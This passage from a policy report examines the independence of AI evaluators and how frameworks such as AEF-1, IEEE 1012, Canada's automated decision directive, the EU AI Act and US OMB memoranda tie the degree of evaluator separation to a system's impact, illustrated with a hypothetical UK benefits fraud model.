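- **Conflicts of interest.** The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator discloses other potential conflicts.

SecureBio, a forum member that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, has published an account of how it keeps its evaluations independent. It sometimes takes money from developers to cover its costs and discloses when it does, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a finding because it is unflattering. If SecureBio withholds anything, it tells readers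 whether the omission affects its conclusions.

AEF-1 was written for the most capable general-purpose models, but its conditions are easy to apply to high-impact AI. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA)'s review of the advances model would probably have failed the first condition, because the IMA does not appear to have run any requests of its own through the model, though nobody has suggested that DWP controlled the IMA.

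The condition on conflicts has attracted the most criticism. Under the AEF-1 checklist, evaluators state whether their staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this wording misses people who recently resigned from one of these companies, recently finished consulting for one, or are waiting for a job offer. METR, another testing organisation in the forum, answered "No" to this question even though one of the people who assessed Anthropic for it was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time.

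The answer was true, but the question was badly drafted. Readers could still find out about the job talks, because Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts seems to have worked even though the specific question did not. But disclosure may not be enough, since readers who know about the talks still don't know how much to discount the findings.

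Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a rival. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company in which Anthropic had invested the year before, as one of its outside assessors. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American cardiologists follow a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

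An evaluator's hope of being invited back creates a subtler pressure. No form can remove it while developers decide who tests their systems. DWP is in the same position as an AI company because it alone holds the claims data.

### What independence is not

An evaluator can be independent without being fair, expert, open or tough, and the reverse is also true, although people often use "independent" to mean one of these qualities.

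An impartial evaluator is objective about the outcome, while an independent one is free from someone else's control. DWP's analysts reported the model's poorer results for older claimants, which their employer would not have wanted to hear. To that extent they were impartial without being independent. An evaluator can also be independent without being impartial. An academic with no connection to a developer may want to find a dramatic failure to publish, and a campaigning charity may have made up its mind before looking at the data.

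Competence is also separate from independence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the largest AI developers, lists methodological independence and additional expertise as different advantages of outside assessment. A group of benefit claimants would be fully independent of the team behind the advances model, but might not include a statistician.

Publishing its fairness assessment made DWP more transparent and let outsiders criticise the analysis, but DWP had still chosen the measures. A bank's validators, by contrast, may be quite independent of the modelling team and publish nothing. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency cannot replace independent auditing at the leading AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

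An independent evaluator does not have to be hostile. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessment that is meant to be constructive rather than punitive, carried out by outsiders to reduce conflicts of interest. Many developers employ a "red team" to attack their own systems, but its members are not independent, because they work for the developer.

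Financial auditors also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance, and US securities rules require both. An auditor is independent in fact if no outside interest affects their judgement. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would believe them capable of impartial judgement.

Independence in appearance is easy to check, but independence in fact is not. Moore's experiments suggest that people cannot reliably detect their own bias, so even a sincere evaluator may be wrong about whether they are independent. Institutions therefore regulate things that outsiders can see, such as shareholdings, fees and past jobs. These rules will exclude some people who would have judged fairly and admit some who will not.

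Much of the argument about AI evaluators concerns whether they appear independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the forum's members share the same charitable donors, some of whom have ties to the AI industry, and that staff move between the industry and the organisations that evaluate it. Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a finding, but critics could almost never prove that, which is why there is a standard of appearance.

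### Hard cases

**A colleague under the same manager**, such as a second data scientist on the team that owns the advances model, could write fresh code, test it on new data and find real mistakes, which is a fair degree of technical independence. But the colleague has no managerial or financial independence, because the manager who writes their appraisal wants the model to stay in use. I would trust this person to say whether the ratios are correct, because somebody else can check that answer, but I would be much more cautious about their view on whether the model should keep running.

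An outside expert who holds shares in the developer can meet all three IEEE parameters, as noted above. If the expert has $50,000 in shares and a damning report would lower the price by 10%, publishing it would cost the expert $5,000. Someone with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the whole stock market might have $500 in that company and would lose $50. Even a holding that small is not obviously harmless, because Moore's auditors leaned towards their supposed client with no money at stake, so it is hard to set a safe threshold between the two. Kalkar and colleagues report that AEF-1 requires people with direct equity to stand aside. This is sensible because experts can sell their shares and there are usually other experts.

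However, an evaluator can easily give shares to someone else. Bak-Coleman imagines one who gives his shares to his sister, and finds no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist that would reveal the transfer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators might have to disclose personal conflicts as well as financial and professional ones, as auditing firms do.

A customer's test team may have its own tools, managers and budget, making it independent of the developer in every respect that IEEE 1012 covers, but still have a financial reason to miss faults. If each tester gets a £5,000 bonus when the system goes live by April, finding a serious fault in March that delays the launch would cost each of them that bonus. The customer's bonus scheme therefore discourages testers from finding faults that the customer may badly want to know about.

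The 2011 bank guidance asked for validators with no stake in whether a model passes. Under the 2026 text, each bank has to decide whether a team with such a stake has "sufficient" independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, rules out any reward contingent on the findings. A launch bonus works like such a reward, although it is not formally tied to the findings. This is the easiest of these problems to solve, because the customer can pay the bonus for something else.

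An auditor who advised on a system's design last year may have to criticise their own advice when criticising the system, even if they no longer have any financial connection with the developer. How much this matters depends on what the auditor is judging. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and later co-wrote an outside report on how models including OpenAI's GPT-4o behave in conversations about mental health. Since the topics differ, the researcher was probably not reviewing their own work, but readers would still want to know that OpenAI had been a client.

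Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advice to the organisations they assess, and the forum's letter bars other significant business with them. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. For comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Requiring the same disclosure from evaluators would place little burden on them, but a 48-month ban applied in December 2026 would exclude nearly everyone who has worked for a company that makes chatbots, including many of those who understand them best, because ChatGPT first appeared about 48 months earlier.

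The last case is **an evaluator that is an AI model made by the developer**. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, says that automated tests, often graded by a language model, are increasingly central to evaluation. For example, a company that sells software for summarising job applications might use its own language model to grade the summaries.

Such a grader has no salary or shares, but it may have the same blind spots as the system it is grading. Suppose 10 summaries in every 100 contain a serious error. If the grader catches 80% of errors of every kind, it will find 8 of the 10. Now suppose half the errors come from a misunderstanding the grader shares, such as what a foreign qualification means, and it never notices these. It will catch 80% of the other 5, which is 4, and the company will report an error rate of 4% when the true rate is 10%. Testing more summaries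 will not help, because the grader will miss the same kind of error every time. Language models also tend to prefer their own writing to that of other models, which would lower the reported error rate further.

A model from another company would probably share some of these blind spots, but fewer, since developers train their models on much of the same text. It is better to treat the AI as a tool and ask whether the people using it are independent. If the developer chose the grader, wrote its instructions and reported the score, the developer was the evaluator. Under IEEE 1012, evaluators may share the developer's tools if they test them first. An outside team could have people mark a few hundred summaries by hand, compare their marks with the model's, and then decide how far to rely on it.

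## Tiers of separation and how rules match them to impact

A rule cannot list every relationship that might bias an evaluator, so most rules name a tier of separation, which is a level of organisational distance from the developer. Engineers, inspectors and governments built their scales of separation for different purposes, and the tiers correspond only roughly from one scale to another.

### The scales in use

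The simplest scale has three tiers. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a first-party evaluation comes from the organisation that provides the system, a second-party evaluation from someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party evaluation from a body with neither role. American policy writers often use these terms more loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, uses "third-party assessment" for assessment by any outside party. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the best-known test of Epic's first sepsis model was second-party, because it was done by the University of Michigan, whose hospitals are Epic customers.

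Software engineers grade the arrangement between the two teams. The 2004 edition of the IEEE 1012 standard, IEEE (2005), describes five common forms. (The active edition, IEEE (2017), dates from 2016.)

- **Classical:** a separate organisation does the evaluation and gives its findings to the developers and the customer's programme managers at the same time.
- **Modified:** the customer hands the project to a main contractor, which builds at least part of the system and also hires the evaluators. They have their own staff and budget but report to the contractor.
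- **Integrated:** the evaluators answer to their own organisation but work beside the developers and comment on unfinished work. Problems get fixed sooner, though the evaluators may start to see the system as its developers do.
- **Internal:** the developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not build the system. The development group controls the money and can divert it when the project runs late.
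- **Embedded:** the developer's staff check that their colleagues follow the agreed procedures. Nobody asks them to run independent tests or to question the design.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, defines three types of body. A Type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying, buying, using or maintaining the things it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit inside an organisation that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body also belongs to such an organisation but may inspect for outsiders. It need not be a separate unit, as long as the same person does not make and inspect the same item.

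The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends the least separation between evaluators and developers. Its Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both.

| Evaluator | Party | IEEE 1012 form | Reports to | ISO/IEC 17020 type | NIST category |
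|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague beside the developers | First | Embedded | Development managers | C at most | Internal expert |
| Another office of the developer | First | Internal | The developer's management | B or C | Internal expert |
| Team hired by the main contractor | Third, if it has no other stake | Modified | The main contractor | A, if otherwise unconnected | Independent assessor |
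| Customer's own test team | Second | Classical or integrated | The customer's managers | B | Independent assessor |
| Outside team working beside the developers | Third | Integrated | The customer, with early feedback to developers | A | Independent assessor |
| Outside team working separately | Third | Classical | The customer and the developers together | A | Independent assessor |
| Public evaluator | Third | Closest to classical | Parliament or its own board | A | Independent assessor |

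The customer's test team rates differently depending on the scale. It can reach the highest IEEE form, but as an inspector it is only Type B because the customer also uses the product. Every row satisfies NIST, including the colleague at the next desk, so a company that advertises an assessment "in line with NIST" tells us very little about separation.

### The advances model at four tiers

DWP could have had its fraud model evaluated at several of these tiers of separation. The costs below are rough illustrations that assume £400 a day for a public employee and £1,000 for a consultant.

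A colleague on the same team would see the code, the claims data and the staff decisions, and would know why the team made choices that nobody wrote down. Ten days of the colleague's work would cost about £4,000. The team's manager could overrule the colleague before anyone else heard about a problem.

Another office in DWP, such as its internal auditors, would have to ask for what it wanted to see, but the data would never leave the department. Two analysts working for six weeks would cost about £24,000. The team that owns the model could not overrule them directly, since a dispute would go to a manager senior to both offices, and in the end to the permanent secretary, who also answers to MPs for the department's record on fraud.

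A contracted auditor sees only what the contract lists. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) might supply an extract of past requests with names removed, or run the auditor's code itself and send back the results. Eighty days of the auditor's work would cost £80,000, and tendering and security vetting can add months. It would be improper for DWP to rewrite the auditor's opinion, but it could set a narrow question, keep the report private, and hire a different auditor next time.

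The National Audit Office is the obvious public evaluator. It has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs, so it could see more than the contractor even though it is more separate from DWP. It would pay around £200,000 from its own budget for four people to work for six months, and DWP's staff would spend time answering their questions. DWP can dispute facts in a draft but cannot overrule the published conclusions. The main drawback is delay, because public auditors usually examine a system after it has been running for some time.

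Even the most expensive option would cost about 4% of the £5.0 million that DWP gave as the upper limit of the model's direct savings over three years. Cost alone would not rule it out for this model, but a public auditor has few people who can test a classifier and must examine the whole government. At all four tiers, DWP would still decide whether to keep the model running.

### Canada's four levels

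Canada's official tiers are unusually explicit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The institution answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

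| Level | Typical impact | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | None |
| 2 | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert, one report | None |
| 3 | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert, one report | Deputy head of the institution |
| 4 | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts, two independent reports | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

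The review requirements come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the approvals from the directive as amended in 2023. The approvals may have changed since then, because the secretariat planned to publish the results of a further review in late spring 2025, according to its page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

The number of reviewers rises with impact, but their independence from the department increases only slightly. At levels 2 and 3, the expert may come from any Canadian government, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a contractor. At level 4, the 2023 text limits government experts to those from three federal bodies with technical staff, including Statistics Canada, but still allows a contractor. The department selects the reviewers at every level and pays any fee. It can also publish the system's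 specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of using reviewers.

For more separation, the guide advises departments to choose reviewers from outside the department, avoid closely related offices, and be wary of arrangements where two departments review each other. It treats payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest, which the department must assess and mitigate.

Canadian peer reviewers mostly judge documents. They check the department's answers and evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and have access to the model where possible. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The final report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who considers it before launch but does not have to accept it. The department must then publish either the report or a plain-language summary that it writes in consultation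 with the reviewer.

There is little evidence of compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of published assessments among the directive's challenges. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the 2023 amendments then required institutions to publish both peer reviews and assessments before launch. A year later, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published impact assessments, five years after the directive began. Scassa's *Canada's proposed AI Register* notes that departments are meant to put their assessments on the government's open data portal, but only some are there.

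Comparing those 18 with the 409 systems in the federal AI register of November 2025 would not give a compliance rate, because most of the 409 probably never needed an assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of them serve internal efficiency, which leaves about 57. Those 57 can't be used to calculate a rate either, because some will not make or support decisions about clients and some arrived after the count of 18. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* offers a better clue to compliance. It reports that nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department, which probably does not run half of the federal government's automated decisions about the public.

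### The EU's routes to market

The EU's AI Act calls its main regulated category "high-risk". Providers, roughly the Act's word for developers, must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it or put it into service. Most providers may do this assessment themselves, but whether they can depends on the kind of system.

- **Hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the other listed uses apart from biometrics.** The provider follows "internal control". It checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. No outsider takes part.
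- **Biometrics, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition.** A provider that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, may choose internal control. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such assessments. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.
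- **AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices.** The provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body.

The independence rules for notified bodies are fairly strict. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Bak-Coleman found that last condition missing from AEF-1. The body's managers and assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI, and the body may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. But the provider normally chooses its notified body.

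These routes don't match impact very closely. Software that guesses shoppers' moods from their faces could need assessment by a notified body, while software that helps decide who keeps a disability benefit never does. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience mainly in product safety. The Commission can extend it later. This reasoning is respectable, since a weak certificate may be worse than none, but it means that an outside check in the EU depends more on whether inspectors already exist than on how much a mistake could harm someone.

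If DWP were a department in an EU country and its advances model counted as high-risk, DWP would be the provider and would assess its own model. The Act would require DWP to do more than it does now, with documentation, monitoring and risk management to a common standard, but would not require an outside evaluator.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

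Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the standards they are supposed to follow. For biometrics, who evaluates a system also depends on those standards. A provider must use an outside assessor until a harmonised standard or substitute exists, after which any provider that applies it in full can assess itself. Outside assessment under the Act could therefore become rarer as the standards mature.

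### Confidence is a different scale

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed another set of tiers for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks, sometimes a few months, on one system. They send it queries, see a limited amount of private information and take the company's statements largely at face value. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They would probably miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and they would not catch deliberate concealment.

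An AAL-2 audit takes months. Auditors get partial access to the system's workings, interview staff, rerun a sample of the company's tests, and check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, evaluators stay for years, with full access to models and authority to look at anything, and should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who would not trust the company at all. Several separately chosen teams would make unannounced inspections and check the computing hardware for tampering.

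Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, which matched the best practice at the time, as the baseline for advanced AI, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible during 2027 if investment began soon.

The auditor is an outsider at all four levels, so AAL-1 and AAL-3 do not differ in organisational distance. The independence rules tighten at higher levels, with cooling-off periods and limits on dependence on one client starting at AAL-2, but most of the added confidence comes from time, access and the freedom to investigate suspicions. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so high confidence does not imply a favourable finding.

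Suppose again that the advances model flags 6% of requests from older claimants and 4% from younger ones. If a public evaluator gets a sample of 200 requests from each group, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200), or about 2.2 percentage points. The true gap is 2 points, so the evaluator could easily see no gap, or one twice as large. A DWP analyst with 20,000 requests from each group has a standard error of 0.22 points and would almost certainly detect the gap.

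The evaluator's "no disparity found" would come from a more independent source but deserve much less confidence. Readers need to know the evaluator's distance from the developer to judge how much to worry that it wanted a particular answer, and the assurance level to judge how likely it was to find a different one. A law that specifies only who must evaluate a system can produce many reviews like the Independent Monitoring Authority's, in which the reviewer was highly independent but apparently did no testing.

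### More impact, more separation?

Most of these schemes follow, at least loosely, the principle that a system with more impact needs an evaluator more separate from its developer. IEEE 1012 applies this most directly, assigning software one of four integrity levels based on how bad an error would be and how likely the conditions that produce it are. Classical evaluation is the norm at level 4, where an error could cause deaths or the loss of an entire mission, and modified evaluation suits level 3.

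It makes sense to require more separation for systems that could do more harm. Suppose an outside evaluator costs £100,000 more than an internal one and lowers the chance of launching with a serious fault by 5 percentage points. The extra money is well spent if such a fault would do more than £2 million of harm (£100,000 / 0.05). Good evaluators are also scarce, so it seems better to send them to the systems that can hurt people most than to spread them evenly.

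But impact is only one part of that calculation. The 5 points depend on how much the developer wants a particular answer, how much room the question leaves for judgement, and how much an outsider can understand. A colleague can check DWP's ratios well enough however high the stakes, while distance probably helps with harder judgements even for a fairly minor system. An outsider who does not know the data can also do worse than an insider, and then no level of impact justifies the extra distance. IEEE partly allows for this by providing internal evaluation for projects where staff knowledge outweighs objectivity and nobody has specified a degree of independence.

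Impact is also harder to measure than the ladders suggest. An honest claimant would typically be delayed by one day, which would suggest level 1 for the advances model on Canada's scale, with no peer review. But if the model flagged 5% of 1.4 million requests (an invented rate), 70,000 people a year would face a check, and some of those who waited longest would have no money for food. IEEE's scheme could rate the model very differently. It classes "some financial or social loss" as a marginal consequence, one step above the mildest, but software with a marginal consequence at the highest likelihood is placed at level 3 of 4.

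Canada's immigration department, for example, uses a system to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity and to approve some applicants' eligibility automatically. Officers make every refusal. The department assessed the system at level 2 and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", mainly because the software sorts applications and automates only positive findings. The National Research Council, a federal research body, did the peer review. It focused on the modelling, praised the approach and suggested trying more complex models. The department declined because those models would be harder to explain.

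*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' Reddit posts. People described waiting times that had grown from around 210 days to more than 390, and plans that depended on the decision, such as a time-limited job offer or a mother's hope that her parents could come for a birth. The posts show that waiting can itself be a serious harm, but they cannot show that the sorting software caused any delay. Forums also attract frustrated people, and only about 5% of the discussions concerned this visa. The assessment gave little detail on how the sorting affects processing, and only nine of its 65 questions about risk invited a long answer. Level 2 may still be right, but a reviewer who concentrates on the classifier would struggle to judge whether it is.

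A system's impact can also grow after launch, for example if a department starts using a sorting tool to decide who gets an interview. In Canada, only a new assessment can change the system's impact level. The department must do one when the system's function or scope changes, so reassessment depends on the department noticing the change and admitting that it matters.

### Who decides the level

Under all these rules, someone who usually works for the developer or deployer classifies the system before anyone evaluates it. Classification is also an evaluation, with the same temptations as the later ones. It may be the easiest to get wrong, because it comes early and rests on predictions, and because a low-impact classification can save the team months of work.

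Canada's guide addresses part of the problem by making it a peer reviewer's first task to check the questionnaire answers and confirm the impact level. If the reviewer finds a discrepancy, the review should stop until the department resolves it. But only systems at level 2 or above get a reviewer. Someone outside the team could notice a level 3 system wrongly placed at level 2, but no reviewer would see the same system if the department placed it at level 1, which is the mistake that helps the department most.

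The scoring also leaves room for honest error. The questionnaire asks about risk and about steps the department has taken to reduce it, and the same team normally answers both sets of questions. A high enough score on the second set reduces the risk score by 15%. Level 3 begins just above 50%, so the deduction would move a project scoring 58% from level 3 to level 2. The number of peer reviewers would stay the same, but under the 2023 text the deputy head would no longer have to approve the system.

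Some systems fall outside the tiers altogether. Canadian immigration officers also use a tool called Chinook, which condenses long visa files into short summaries. Lawyers complained that officers were relying on the summaries and refusing applicants in generic language. Das, Ahmed and colleagues report that the department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. A tool can fit that description and still strongly influence decisions. A definition based on whether officers rely on a tool may cover Chinook, which a definition based on the underlying technology will miss.

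Under the EU Act, a system on the list of high-risk uses is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement, documents it and must show regulators the documentation if they ask. This exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or reliability. A fraud score would therefore probably not qualify, though a department could still argue that fraud detection was never on the list. Regulators can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they first have to find it among all the systems that providers judged not to be high-risk.

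Some engineering projects already have evaluators do the classifying. When a project reuses existing software, the IEEE 1012 standard has the verification team assign the integrity level based on how the project will use it. Doing this for government AI would mean sending every system to an outside evaluator, including hundreds that summarise meetings or sort email, and the tiers are meant to avoid that expense.

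As a cheaper check, Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat could draw 20 level 1 assessments at random each year and have outsiders score them again. If one in ten level 1 systems belonged at a higher level, the chance of the sample including at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Departments would not know which assessments the secretariat would pick, so all of them would have some reason to answer carefully.

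## The reviewer inside the agency: US federal practice

Before an official at a US federal agency accepts the risk of using a high-impact AI system, someone in the same agency who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. The rule is the same for all high-impact AI, whereas Canada asks for more reviewers as a system's impact rises.

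### From evaluation to review

The Biden administration's version of the rule was more strongly worded. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, required agencies to "independently evaluate the AI", but the evaluators only had to read documents, not test the system. The Trump administration's M-25-21 calls the same step an independent review.

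| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | At least the impact assessment and real-world test results | The impact assessment |
| Question | Does the system work as intended, and do its benefits outweigh its risks? | Does the assessment have gaps or raise concerns? |
| Reviewer | Chief AI officer, AI oversight board or an office that already does testing, if not directly involved in development | Anyone in the agency not involved in development |
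| Use of the findings | Part of an existing release or oversight process | Added to the assessment and shared with the official who accepts the risk |
| Later checks | At least yearly, overseen by an internal authority outside development and operation | Periodic human review where feasible, by anyone |

The material has changed less than the names have. An assessment under M-25-21 must cover the model's capability and the data used to test it. A careful reviewer will therefore probably ask for the test results too, but the memorandum does not expressly give the reviewer a right to them.

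The new question matters more. Suppose an assessment shows that a fraud model flags nine honest claimants for every fraudster. The assessment has no gap, but the model may still do more harm than good. In 2024 the evaluator had to judge whether it did, but a reviewer today can list the false alarms as a concern and leave the signing official to weigh them.

Neither memorandum gives the reviewer a veto. M-24-10 came closer because it required agencies to build the evaluation into a process such as the authorization to operate, a senior official's formal permission to run an IT system. Vought's memorandum kept the acceptance of AI risk separate from that authorization. M-24-10 also said that agencies "should not use the AI" if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

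Vought's text is stricter in two small ways. It excludes anyone involved in development, not just those "directly" involved, and it guarantees that the reviewer's comments reach the person who signs. But it drops the yearly check by someone involved in neither development nor operation. A model can become less accurate as the people it scores change, and the staff who run it may now be the only ones checking for that.

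### From determination to signature

Suppose a US benefits agency had built DWP's advances model. Under M-25-21, it would go through these steps:

1. An official decides whether the use is high-impact. Fraud detection is on OMB's list, so the agency must presume that it is.
2. The agency tests the model in a way that reflects the outcomes it expects in real use, and plans how to reduce the risks.
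3. Staff write the impact assessment. They compare the model's expected benefit with the existing process, describe the data, estimate the costs, set dates for reassessment, and consider the effects on privacy and civil rights of using the AI and of not using it.
4. The independent reviewer reads the assessment and comments on it.
5. The agency adds the comments to the assessment and gives them to the official who will decide whether to accept the risk.
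6. That official signs.

A good reviewer would question the gaps in DWP's fairness figures and its definition of a correct flag. To meet the requirement, the signing official would have to receive these comments but, even if they were damning, would not have to answer them or wait for the team to act on them.

The agency must also monitor the model, train the staff who use it, and, where appropriate, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. If the agency does not follow the minimum practices, it must stop using the AI.

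OMB wants agencies to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose an official who answers for the results of the programme that uses the AI. For the advances model, that might be the head of the team responsible for reducing fraud. This person would know the problem well but also be under pressure to get the model running.

The public learns little about the review. M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the assessment, the comments or the name of the official who signed, whereas Canadian departments must publish the peer review or a summary. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies answer a multiple-choice question about whether an independent review has taken place, and only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

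### Deciding that a use is not high-impact

An agency can avoid the procedure by finding that a use on OMB's list does not meet the definition. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could make this finding, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make the finding and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overturn it, and the agency must publish a summary.

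Agencies have often decided that AI uses OMB presumes to be high-impact are not. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, they did so for 110 uses, while 445 kept the label. Many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, called that definition "extremely narrow". Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine.

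According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 85% of the rights- or safety-impacting uses that could be traced from 2024 to 2025 kept an equivalent label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and gave eight others the label for the first time. They based more than half of the downgrades on the "principal basis" test. OMB had also used that phrase in M-24-10, so the new wording may not explain all of these findings.

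Hiring is a harder case because it is on OMB's list, but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category, as *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports. A footnote in M-25-21 gives OPM some support, since AI can play a part in a listed activity without being the principal basis for the outcome. But if a tool ranked 300 applicants and a manager read only the top 20 applications, the tool's ranking would be the basis for rejecting the other 280.

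The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the department's internal watchdog, found a similar problem with chatbots. According to the inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, the department classed a tool that drafts clinical notes as high-impact, but not VA GPT or Microsoft's Copilot Chat, two general chat tools that staff also used in clinical work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspector general called that comparison "flawed" because these tools synthesise information, as quoted in FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*.

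The inspector general also concluded that the leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced their oversight decisions. The trade publication U.S. Medicine reported that one VA leader had understood OMB's guidance as an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", a reading close to what OMB wrote.

A product's risk label will often be wrong for some of its uses. A chatbot poses little risk when it summarises meetings, but the same chatbot can put a wrong dose in a patient's notes. The VA accepted the recommendation to consider whether its chat tools need the safeguards it applies to the note-drafting tool.

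### Waivers and pilots

A chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices, including the independent review, for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB also told agencies to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April 2026.

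Agencies have reported very few waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* covers about 20 of the compliance plans that agencies published in 2025. Nearly all the plans described a process for waivers, but none of the agencies reported granting one. In April 2026, the Department of Energy listed a waiver of the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently did not need the waiver.

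The small number of waivers may not mean that agencies are following the rules, because finding that a use is not high-impact takes less effort than a waiver, needs no yearly renewal, and removes all the minimum practices at once. M-24-10 let agencies ask OMB for extensions of up to a year, but M-25-21 does not. An agency that was not ready by the April deadline therefore had to stop using the AI, waive the missing practices, or find that the use was not high-impact.

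The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since broadened its own waivers. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Wilkinson (2026) reports that the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's directive, including its bans on certain uses. OMB's conditions presumably still apply to waivers of the minimum practices, but the officer alone can waive the safeguards DHS added.

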